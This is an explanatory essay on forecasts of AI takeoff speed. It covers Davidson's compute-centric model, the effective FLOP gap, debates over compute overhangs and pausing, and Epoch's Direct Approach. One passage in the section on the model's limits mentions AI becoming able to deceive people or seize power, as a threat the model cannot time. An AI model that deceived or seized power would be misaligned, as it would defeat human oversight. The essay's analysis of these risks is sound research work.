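Whether enough time is left for a slow takeoff depends on how much harder AGI is to build than AI that is merely very useful, and on how quickly developers close that gap. Cotra had estimated a date and Christiano had described takeoff, but neither had done both. Davidson (2023) did both in one calculation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Epoch turned the report's equations into a program, the Full Takeoff Model, which anyone can run online with their own inputs.

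Davidson kept Cotra's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. But he made progress in chips and algorithms depend on how much research people do, whereas Cotra had it follow fixed trends. He also let AI take over part of that research before AGI arrives.

Takeoff in the model starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate them all. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organizations could profitably hand it over within a year by making this a priority, and if the world had enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Since workers earn about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought the AI of early 2023 could automate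 less than 1% of tasks.

### How far apart the two levels are

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AGI to that needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), though he finds anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. In his central case, using 2020 algorithms, it takes 10³² FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all of them.

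The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and it points in different directions:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP, and developers had already used 3 × 10²⁴ | Less than 12 OOMs |
| A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would probably still fall short of the 20% level | Less than 9 OOMs |
| The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 OOMs |
| The relation between brain size and intelligence | About 2 OOMs |
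| Some tasks might need training with feedback after months instead of seconds | More than 5 OOMs |
| Companies find it hard to automate only part of a job | A smaller gap than otherwise |

For the comparison with GPT models, Davidson tried to judge how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which had used about 300 times less effective compute. He guessed that AI at the 20% level would need two more improvements of that size to reach AGI, which would take about 10⁵ (300 × 300) times more effective compute.

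The estimate from brains starts with studies of people, in which a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10%, so it would add around 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and 155. By Chinchilla's rule, a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full report, illustrates a weakness of this argument with a pocket calculator, which can multiply seven-digit numbers even though a person with an IQ of 45 can't. If AI is far better at some tasks than at others, it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest.

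The difficulty of partial automation has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. If preparing the plan takes an employee as long as writing the presentation, the company gains nothing until the AI can do nearly the whole job. Many jobs could then become automatable at about the same time.

The gap is also smaller if AGI is easier to build. Davidson's best guess falls to two or three OOMs if AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rises to five or six if it needs 10³⁸ or more. These are judgments, and someone who weighed the same evidence slightly differently could easily choose a gap a hundred times larger or smaller.

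### How quickly developers cross the gap

The compute side of the model rests on one equation:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Here "software" means the efficiency of the algorithms, and "dollars" means spending on the largest training run. Because these quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so Davidson could estimate each one separately.

For research he used a standard model from economics, in which each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the result *r* times:

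growth of the result = *r* × growth of cumulative research

The model allows for ideas getting harder to find, because each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. From past data on graphics chips, Davidson estimated an *r* of 5.2 for hardware, so doubling cumulative research multiplies FLOP per dollar by about 37. Cumulative spending on chip research was growing by only about 5% a year, so FLOP per dollar was growing by 26% a year. Even if yearly spending suddenly began to grow by 17% a year, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10% annual growth, because it includes decades of earlier research.

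For software, the ImageNet data implied an *r* of 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, the same cautious adjustment Cotra made. With research growing by 25% a year, software improves by 31% a year and doubles about every 2.2 years.

Spending depends on what Davidson calls "wake up", the moment when investors and governments grasp how valuable AI could be. His best guess is that this happens when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. He guesses that worldwide spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, based on how long it takes to build a chip factory and how fast countries increased munitions production in the Second World War. Developers also put a growing share of the world's chips into a single training run. He calls these growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

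| What grows after "wake up" | Continuous growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% |
| FLOP per dollar | About 25% at first, then faster |
| Worldwide spending on chips | 22% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 75%, until it reaches a limit |

Together these add up to about 150%, so effective compute grows 4.6-fold a year, or by about 0.7 OOMs. Once the share of chips reaches its limit, the other three sources provide about 0.4 OOMs a year.

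### What changes when AI does research

So far, only people do the research. To add AI, Davidson divides research into many tasks and lets AI take over a growing fraction *f* of them. In the simplest version of the equation, the research done each year is

research = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. If *f* is zero, only people count, and if it is one, only compute does. Suppose that the number of people grows by 25% a year and the compute by 100%. When AI does half the tasks, research grows by half of each, or 62.5% a year. AI contributes more growth than the original 25% from people once it does more than a quarter of the tasks.

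This creates two feedback loops. Better algorithms and chips allow larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more research tasks. Better algorithms and chips also let developers run more copies of the AI on each task it can already do. Both effects increase the amount of research done, so algorithms and chips improve faster. AI that automates other work also makes the whole economy grow faster, which leaves more money for chips.

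The simplest equation ignores bottlenecks. If AI can design a thousand experiments a day but people have to check each one, most of the designs are useless. The full model therefore limits how much the automated tasks can make up for the rest. When AI takes over half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on the other half, so output at least doubles. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI on the automated half could raise output up to eightfold. At 20% automation, output would grow by a factor of only about 1.25 to 2, so the feedback is modest at first and becomes powerful as AI approaches AGI.

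After AGI, better software can speed up further software progress even with a fixed number of chips. If 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the research done so far and *r* is 1.25, software becomes 2.4 times as efficient, and the same chips can run 2,400 researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work but only ten months, and later doublings get shorter still. If *r* were 0.8, the second doubling would take almost fourteen months and progress would slow down. Acceleration requires an *r* above one. Davidson and Houlden later put the median at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, so both outcomes remain plausible.

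Davidson expects the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take a month or less, because the chips that trained AGI could also run an enormous number of copies. In one example in the full report, a doubling at that point requires four million years of human research, but developers can run 100 million AGIs. He therefore expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, although slow experiments could delay the copies' research.

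### From eight years to three

Davidson first calculated takeoff without any help from AI. Of the four OOMs in the gap, one comes from putting a larger share of the world's chips into the largest run. The other three, at 0.4 a year, take about eight years. His later estimates added more detail:

| Estimate | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no research by AI | About 8 years |
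| Full model, no research by AI | About 12 years |
| Full model with research by AI, best-guess inputs | About 5 years |
| Median over many inputs | About 3 years |

The full model is slower at first because it includes complications such as the time factories need to produce new chips. Research by AI then makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

To get the last figure, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. He redrew the other inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many large gaps, since a very large gap below AGI would put the 20% level within reach of existing models. The median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs and takeoff to about four years. Takeoff fell further, to about three years, because some runs assumed that AI research is easier to automate than other work. In those runs, AI already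 does much of the research when takeoff begins.

Davidson also ran the model with a lower median requirement for AGI, 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and gave his own probabilities after considering what the model leaves out. All three distributions assume that full automation happens by 2100:

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Model, median 10³⁶ FLOP | Model, median 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own view |
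|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own distribution is wider at both ends because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability, which could make takeoff very short, and for delays in building and using AI, which could make it longer. The model's median rises from 2.9 years to 4.3 if takeoff is measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, because this measurement starts before AI has done much to speed up its own development.

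### If AGI is easier to build, it comes sooner and takeoff is faster

The model connects timelines with takeoff speed through how hard AGI is to build. If AGI needs less compute, someone can train it sooner, and there is less room for a large gap between today's AI and AGI.

As an example, suppose that the largest training run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and that effective compute grows by half an OOM every year. The gaps in the table are in line with the ones Davidson suggests for each level of difficulty:

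| | Easier AGI | Harder AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute that AGI needs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Effective FLOP gap | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| AI can do 20% of tasks | 2029 | 2037 |
| AGI | 2033 | 2045 |
| Length of takeoff | 4 years | 8 years |

Spare chips strengthen the effect. Davidson estimated that the world's graphics chips could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and that one training run might realistically use a tenth of that, about 1,000 times as much as the largest run so far. He expected increased spending by developers to shrink this factor to between 10 and 100 by 2030. If developers in the easier case could still put ten times as large a share of the world's chips into a training run, and did so within a year of reaching the 20% level, they would cross half the gap by doing so, and takeoff would last two years instead of four.

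In the full report's most extreme case, one company buys most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. That one purchase is enough to cross the gap if the gap is two orders of magnitude or less.

The spare chips are a compute overhang. Yudkowsky's overhang grew during the search for a missing idea, but the one in Davidson's model shrinks as developers use up the spare chips, so it is largest if AGI is near.

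Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP brings the median date of full automation forward from 2043 to 2033 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. In Davidson's own estimates, given in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the same change raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year from about 25% to 40%.

It also explains why he found it hard to get a very slow takeoff. If AI at the 20% level is worth trillions of dollars a year, investment and research by AI will quickly raise effective compute. Over ten years, that growth covers many orders of magnitude. Takeoff can last longer than ten years only if AGI is much harder still, and Davidson had to assume a requirement of at least 10³⁸ FLOP to get that result.

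Davidson built part of this link into the model as an assumption. When drawing inputs for the 10,000 runs, he made large gaps more likely to go with high requirements. He reasoned that if AGI needs a kind of training that takes a great deal of compute, a good deal of useful AI probably doesn't. He later thought he had made the inputs in general too closely correlated. But the upper limit on the gap doesn't depend on this correlation. If AGI needs only 100 times as much effective compute as today's largest model, the gap between AGI and any weaker but useful AI still to come can be at most a factor of 100.

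### If the difficulty is fixed, a faster takeoff means later AGI

Now suppose everyone agrees that AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP but disagrees about the gap. If the gap is wide, AI can do 20% of tasks long before AGI, so it has years to speed up research and attract investment. Developers have to get most of the way to AGI without that help if the gap is narrow.

Say that the largest run uses 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. Effective compute then grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by one OOM a year afterwards:

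| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| AI can do 20% of tasks | 2040 | 2045 |
| AGI | 2044 | 2047 |
| Length of takeoff | 4 years | 2 years |

The takeoff is two years shorter, but AGI comes three years later. Davidson found the same trade-off when he tried different gaps in the full model. The example matches his result because progress in it is 2.5 times as fast after the 20% level, which is roughly how much research by AI speeds up takeoff in his simulations.

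This gives a firmer basis to Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner. In the example, with difficulty fixed, the slower takeoff brings very useful AI five years earlier and AGI three years earlier.

So the same model gives one reason to expect a fast takeoff if AGI is near and another to expect a slow one. The two are compatible because they concern different questions. Someone who learns that AGI is easy to build should expect it sooner and expect a faster takeoff. Someone who learns only that useful AI is surprisingly close to AGI in difficulty should expect a faster takeoff but later AGI.

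Davidson's plot of the simulations includes both effects. The horizontal axis gives the year AI could first automate all cognitive tasks, and the vertical axis gives how many years earlier it could first automate 20% of them. A simulation that reaches 20% in 2032 and 100% in 2035 would appear at 2035 and three years. Difficulty and the gap both vary between simulations, so the plot can't show the effect of changing only one.

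For someone who doesn't know how hard AGI is, the link through difficulty probably matters more. In Davidson's tests, the compute needed to train AGI affected takeoff speed more than any other input, including the gap, and estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude. News that AGI is near is therefore mostly evidence that AGI is easy, and so that takeoff will be fast. The exception is news that AI is already speeding up research while still far from AGI. That speedup would also bring AGI closer, but it would point to a wide gap and a longer takeoff.

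### Continuous but fast

Davidson's model links short timelines to a fast takeoff without assuming that AGI requires a missing insight. In the model, new algorithmic ideas only raise effective compute, and AI ability rises continuously but steeply with effective compute, which makes takeoff fast.

Even if progress is continuous, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about 60% that it lasts less than five. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points next to it but nobody would want to ski down. The model's median growth rates before full automation show how the slope steepens:

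| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. Davidson points out that world output would take longer to double than the table suggests, because companies in the model start using AI as soon as it can do a task.

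Davidson gave about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate happening at once. Allowing for jumps raised his probability of a takeoff in under one year from 15% to 25%. Smaller jumps presumably account for some of that increase, since it is more than six percentage points. He expected most very fast takeoffs to be continuous.

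That 6% is Davidson's own judgment, not an output of the model. He considered the argument from chimpanzees and humans and the record of past technologies, and found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing. The simulations show that a fast takeoff doesn't require a jump, but they can't test how likely a jump is, because the equations assume that progress is continuous.

### What the model leaves out

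Davidson lists several limits. The model includes compute and algorithms but not data, which could make takeoff slower or faster depending on how quickly developers can collect good data or build realistic tasks for AI to practice on. It predicts quantities such as the share of tasks AI could automate, but it can't predict when AI will become able to deceive people or seize power. If a narrow system became dangerous before it could do much of the economy's work, the time from 20% to 100% of tasks would be the wrong thing to watch.

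If companies are slow to use early AI in research, it speeds up progress less, so both AGI and the end of takeoff come later. But if people adopt stronger systems more quickly than weaker ones, the effects of AI could grow faster than its abilities. Davidson guessed that if AI is under human control, it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing over 95%, compared with three years to go from being able to do 20% to being able to do over 95%.

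Alexander also doubted Davidson's best guess that "wake up" would come around 2034. That already looked much too late a few months after the report's first draft, because ChatGPT was attracting money and attention. He also noticed that forecasters can keep adjusting a model with many inputs until its date sounds reasonable. Davidson's 2043 was well within the range of forecasts at the time. It was also later than Cotra's updated median of 2040, even though Davidson had added an acceleration that her original model lacked.

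However, when Alexander tried different inputs, the date changed much more easily than the shape of the curves. Progress still sped up sharply near AGI unless he assumed that extra researchers hardly help, assumed that bottlenecks almost completely cancel the benefits of automation, or used Davidson's cautious settings for every input. The acceleration is therefore a more robust result than any date, though it still depends on guesses about how much research AI can do without waiting for experiments.

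Alexander's most important criticism is that the model assumes away MIRI's main worry, which is that someone will invent a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning. Such an AI need not arrive at any particular level of training compute, and no choice of gap represents it properly. Davidson accepted that he was not really modeling this possibility. Someone who holds the key-insight view can therefore accept all of Davidson's arithmetic and still expect a new kind of AI to arrive first.

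### What newer data do to the dates

Davidson's report gives a median of 2043 for full automation across all the simulations, and 2044 for the run with best-guess inputs. Cotra's method gives 2053 with the same distribution of requirements, so Davidson's additions brought full automation forward by ten years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the model's original forecast as 2040, possibly referring to a version in which AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. That option makes Davidson's best guess about five years earlier.

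Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which fits the 2030 date John Crox got from newer figures. Epoch's later GATE model, which takes a similar approach, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

Davidson and Houlden put recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. By a rough calculation, that rate would take training runs from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 to a requirement of 10³⁶ in about 2034, even if AI never sped up research. If the requirement were 10³¹, they would reach it in about 2029. Faster growth explains most of the shift away from the 2040s, but a date before 2030 also needs a lower requirement or a lot of help from AI in research.

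At the newer growth rate of tenfold a year, takeoff across a gap of four OOMs takes four years without any research by AI, half as long as in Davidson's simple calculation. But much of the recent growth has come from larger training runs, which use up the spare chips that could have made takeoff even faster.

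## 2023: OpenAI's claim that earlier AGI means a slower takeoff

In 2023, Altman wrote in a footnote to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". The footnote included a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. In Davidson's model, by contrast, the room developers have to raise spending makes takeoff faster if AGI comes soon.

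If he was right, the old pairing is backwards, at least for a takeoff that starts at AGI. The argument has four steps:

1. The world's stock of chips grows every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI.
2. If AGI arrives while chips are scarce, its developers can run only a few copies of it.
3. They then have to wait for factories to make more chips, which limits how fast the copies can improve AI.
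4. If AGI arrives later, the world already has far more chips than one AGI needs. Developers can run a huge number of copies at once, and AI improves suddenly.

### The argument in 2010

The philosopher Carl Shulman and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg presented this reasoning at a conference in Munich, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The paper started from a forecast by Moravec and others that cheap computers would overtake the human brain within several decades, and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades. On that forecast, such AI would probably exist before 2060.

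In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk, Sandberg noted that critics usually attack the second step because having a fast computer doesn't mean anyone knows how to program a mind. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that the necessary ideas and experiments have to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year probably can't do what a thousand can do in ten years.

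Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would follow in each case. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need one of the largest computers anyone can afford, with little left over for copies. If software holds it back, an overhang like Yudkowsky's builds up. Suppose that a project has $1 billion for hardware, that running one human-level AI takes all of it in 2030, and that the price of computation halves every two years:

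| Year someone finds the software | Hardware cost of one copy | Copies the project can run |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 2040 | $31 million | 32 |
| 2050 | $1 million | About 1,000 |
| 2060 | $31,000 | About 33,000 |

At that rate, a project that succeeds in 2030 can't run a thousand copies until 2050, unless it raises more money or its AI speeds up chip progress, while a project that succeeds in 2050 can run a thousand on the first day. Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), pointed out that spare hardware could also let each copy think much faster than a person.

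Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that begins at about the pace of progress in chips, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth explosion.

Deep learning has weakened the first half of this argument because, as Davidson noted, the chips that trained an AGI could also run many copies of it. Suppose a company trains an AGI on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days. Producing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so the same chips could produce up to 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough for 350,000 copies working at 10 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, since chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, and much lower if the AI has to reason at great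 length about each problem. Still, even if training the AGI took all of its developer's computing power, the developer could start with many copies working at once.

### Jones's overhang of unspent money

In 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, thought the world might already have an overhang. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published two months after GPT-3, he argued that developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any that existed.

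Jones guessed that GPT-3 had cost $10 million in labor on top of roughly $5 million in training compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. He reasoned that one of them could easily put $1 billion into a model trained with 100 times as much compute, and that cheaper hardware might raise that to 1,000 times. He expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times as large within months.

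Jones also looked for obstacles to scaling. A model with 1,000 times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which he thought the world's books could supply. Linking half a million chips might require new algorithms. The supply of chips was a more definite limit. GPT-3 had needed about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter, so a project 100 times as large would need a whole quarter's sales. Several such projects could exhaust the supply, and nobody could build new chip factories in a few months.

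Nine months later no company had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase, and he admitted that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed the money was there, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than he expected. Google's PaLM, released almost two years after his post, used only about eight times GPT-3's compute. An overhang of this kind can lead to a sudden rise only if somebody decides to spend the money.

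The overhang Shulman and Sandberg describe grows while AI developers lack a necessary idea. The one Jones describes is money that developers could immediately spend on an idea they already have, so it shrinks as they spend it, just as the supply of spare chips does in Davidson's model.

### The case for going early

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz made the fullest case for OpenAI's position in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), although neither worked at OpenAI or fully agreed with the position. They concede that if takeoff were equally slow either way, a long timeline would be safer because people would have more time to prepare. Their case therefore depends on slow takeoff becoming harder to achieve as time passes.

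One argument for this claim concerns coordination between companies rather than hardware. In 2023 there were only a few leading AI companies, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. They were also easy to identify because they needed so much computing power. If they agreed to slow down, they could make takeoff slower than the technology alone would. Later, more companies might be at the frontier, including Chinese ones, which would make agreement harder.

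The other reason is that the compute overhang may have been smaller in 2023 than it would be later, which Hadshar and Lintz thought plausible. A new chip technology, a large rise in investment, or the end of a ban on large training runs could suddenly increase the supply of compute, in the last case if chips had kept accumulating during the ban.

They also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to something they can see, and the public has a chance to adapt. One reader guessed that pressing ahead would remove six months before takeoff and add three months to it, so the trade would break even if time during takeoff were twice as valuable. Another reader thought it was ten times as valuable for safety research, which would make the trade very good. Both estimates are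 guesses, and the trade makes sense only if going faster now lengthens takeoff.

If an overhang is dangerous and somebody will use it eventually, the leading company might do best to use it up as soon as possible. A participant in a related discussion thought the world would have been safer if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would have made the easy gains earlier, later progress would have been slower, and people would have had longer to respond.

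OpenAI predicted in its essay that even a takeoff that starts slowly will probably be quick in its final stages. It also wrote that AGI projects may need to agree to slow down at critical moments. Such an agreement would be unnecessary if scarce chips were sure to keep takeoff slow.

### Steady work and a sudden restart

Some readers of OpenAI's essay didn't see how short timelines could mean less of an overhang. Companies in 2023 could still raise their spending on compute many times over, so if AGI came very soon, they would still have room to spend much more.

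A sympathetic answer is that Altman was comparing steady work with a long break. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, they might be able to run an AGI on a small cluster of computers, or even a laptop, when they started again. If they had kept working, they would have used each generation of chips as it arrived. Both paths could lead to AGI in ten years, but the restart would have a much larger overhang.

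This is a good argument against stopping AI research while chip production continues. It doesn't show that AGI in 2030 would bring a slower takeoff than AGI in 2040 if people worked steadily in both cases.

A reader of Hadshar and Lintz objected that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. Another reader accepted this but thought acceleration could still be a good bet. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and AI is very hard to make safe, and humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they accelerate. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over the two worlds, the chance is 25% if companies accelerate and 3% if they don't. Almost all of the difference comes from the jump to 50%, which assumes that going faster greatly reduces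 the danger.

### Altman's chip factories

In February 2024, news reports said Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics said this contradicted OpenAI's worry that AGI would be dangerous if it arrived when there were many spare chips. OpenAI nevertheless signed computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

Altman's defenders replied that AI developers would use the new chips immediately. Each increase in compute would produce a somewhat better model, whose failures people could study before the next one. They thought the danger would come from suddenly switching a large stock of chips to AI after years of other uses. Some added that anything that speeds up AI now makes a slow takeoff more likely, because useful AI arrives earlier.

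One critic used two thought experiments to show that that last claim can't be true in general. If all the technical progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then carried on as before, AGI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast. Speeding up AI lengthens takeoff only if something else still holds back the final steps.

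In OpenAI's argument, the supply of chips limits the speed of takeoff, so anyone who wants a slow takeoff has strong reason not to expand it. If the obstacle is instead a missing algorithm, additional chips only add to the stock that AGI can use once somebody finds the algorithm. The argument's defenders made a better point when they said that using chips as soon as they are available makes a sudden jump less likely, though more chips can still make a smooth rise faster.

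### Chips, money or algorithms

Much of the disagreement comes from using "overhang" for different kinds of unused capacity. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms as separate sources of effective compute. It assumes that each source can add only a limited number of orders of magnitude, and that takeoff starts when effective compute reaches a fixed total. Under these assumptions, developers who get more from one source before takeoff leave more of the others for later.

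With invented numbers, suppose that takeoff starts after a gain of 10 OOMs, out of 16 that are possible. Rapid spending brings it forward, so chips and algorithms have had less time to improve:

| Source of effective compute | Possible gain | Left at takeoff if spending grows slowly | Left at takeoff if spending grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 0 |
| Cheaper chips | 4 OOMs | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs |
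| Better algorithms | 8 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| Total | 16 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

The total is the same, but rapid spending leaves more to gain from algorithms. AI researchers can make those gains without waiting for a factory to be built, so takeoff is faster even though the developers have used up the whole spending overhang.

The model measures takeoff by the fastest rate of progress once AI can automate about 90% of cognitive work. If developers use up the spending overhang three times as quickly before that point, the rate rises by about 10%. It more than doubles if the model also includes the additional AI researchers that can run on the chips left over from larger training runs. The exact figures mean little because many of the inputs are arbitrary, but Davidson's model also shows a faster takeoff when spending grows faster.

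If spending would have reached its limit before takeoff anyway, raising it earlier doesn't change the model's takeoff speed and gives people longer to study capable AI. A reader also objected that the spending overhang isn't fixed. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so using up the overhang now gives it less time to grow. The model's author agreed that this was worth correcting. It is the best argument on OpenAI's side because it applies even if nobody pauses.

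The answer to whether early AGI means a smaller overhang therefore depends on which kind someone means:

| Kind of overhang | If AGI comes early | If AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in existence, compared with what one AGI needs | Smaller | Larger, especially after a pause in AI research |
| Money that developers could still spend | Larger if they have not yet reached their limits | Smaller if they have, though the limits themselves rise |
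| Algorithmic gains that nobody has found | Larger if heavy spending brought AGI forward | Smaller if research continued |

OpenAI's claim fits the first row, and Jones was writing about the second. The third row is the most worrying for a takeoff that starts at AGI, when AI can do the research itself.

### Altman's later view

In an interview on February 20, 2026 at Express Adda, an event series run by the newspaper *The Indian Express*, Altman predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". He also said AGI was pretty close and superintelligence only a few years away. This forecast combines a short timeline with a fairly fast takeoff, which he argued in 2023 was less likely. It doesn't refute his argument, since takeoff could be faster than he once expected and still slower than it would have been after another decade of chip production.

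Altman has also become more willing to limit progress deliberately. In September 2026 he supported "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman would let the limits rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

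### How compute accumulates during a pause

Slowing down brings back Shulman and Sandberg's concern, because chips can accumulate during the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this for an agreement between two countries to pause AI. Gan's takeoff runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and takes 18 months at full speed. Installed compute doubles every six months even during the pause. Since quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, a two-year pause multiplies compute by 16 and the possible pace by four.

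If a country six months behind the leader secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need 5.74 months. The time doesn't fall by a full factor of four because the follower also relies on ideas that spread from the leader, and extra chips don't make those spread faster.

Gan's equations also give the length of takeoff for a single developer that pauses for two years and then resumes at full speed:

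| Timing of the two-year pause | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months |
| Just before takeoff starts | About 6.5 months |
| Just after takeoff starts | About 30.5 months |

A pause before takeoff makes takeoff much shorter, as the overhang argument predicts. A pause during takeoff makes it longer, because the pause counts toward the time between the two levels, although the remaining progress is just as rapid once work resumes. In both cases, the second level arrives only about a year later than it would have without a pause, because the extra chips let the developer make up the rest of the lost time.

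These results depend on assumed growth rates and on factories continuing to build chips. A pause that also restricted chip production would create a smaller overhang. Sandberg doubted in 2010 that anyone would want to slow progress in chips, but a reader of Hadshar and Lintz thought factories might be easier to restrict than software, because making advanced chips depends on a fragile supply chain that spans several countries.

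## 2023 to 2026: Epoch AI's forecasts from compute trends

Gan had to assume how quickly the stock of chips grows. The research group Epoch AI measures that growth, along with spending, algorithmic progress and the size of training runs. Its staff, who also programmed Davidson's model, have used these trends to make their own forecasts. They use mostly the same data, but their dates differ, sometimes by decades.

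### The Direct Approach: enough compute to fool a judge

Cotra and Davidson had no direct way to work out how much compute AGI needs, so they relied on comparisons with the brain. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch tried to derive the number from scaling laws instead. Barnett first explained the idea in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*. He argues that a model must be competent if it writes scientific papers that an expert judge can't tell from real ones, because any weakness would let the judge tell them apart.

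The reverse isn't true, since a superhuman model might be easy to recognize. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI. The amount needed to imitate researchers is enough, but somebody may find a way that needs less.

To get from papers to FLOP, Barnett used the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Any loss above E reflects the difference between the model's text and real text, and is roughly how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

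A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 units of evidence. That takes 100 tokens on average if the excess loss is 0.0176, and 200 if it is half as large.

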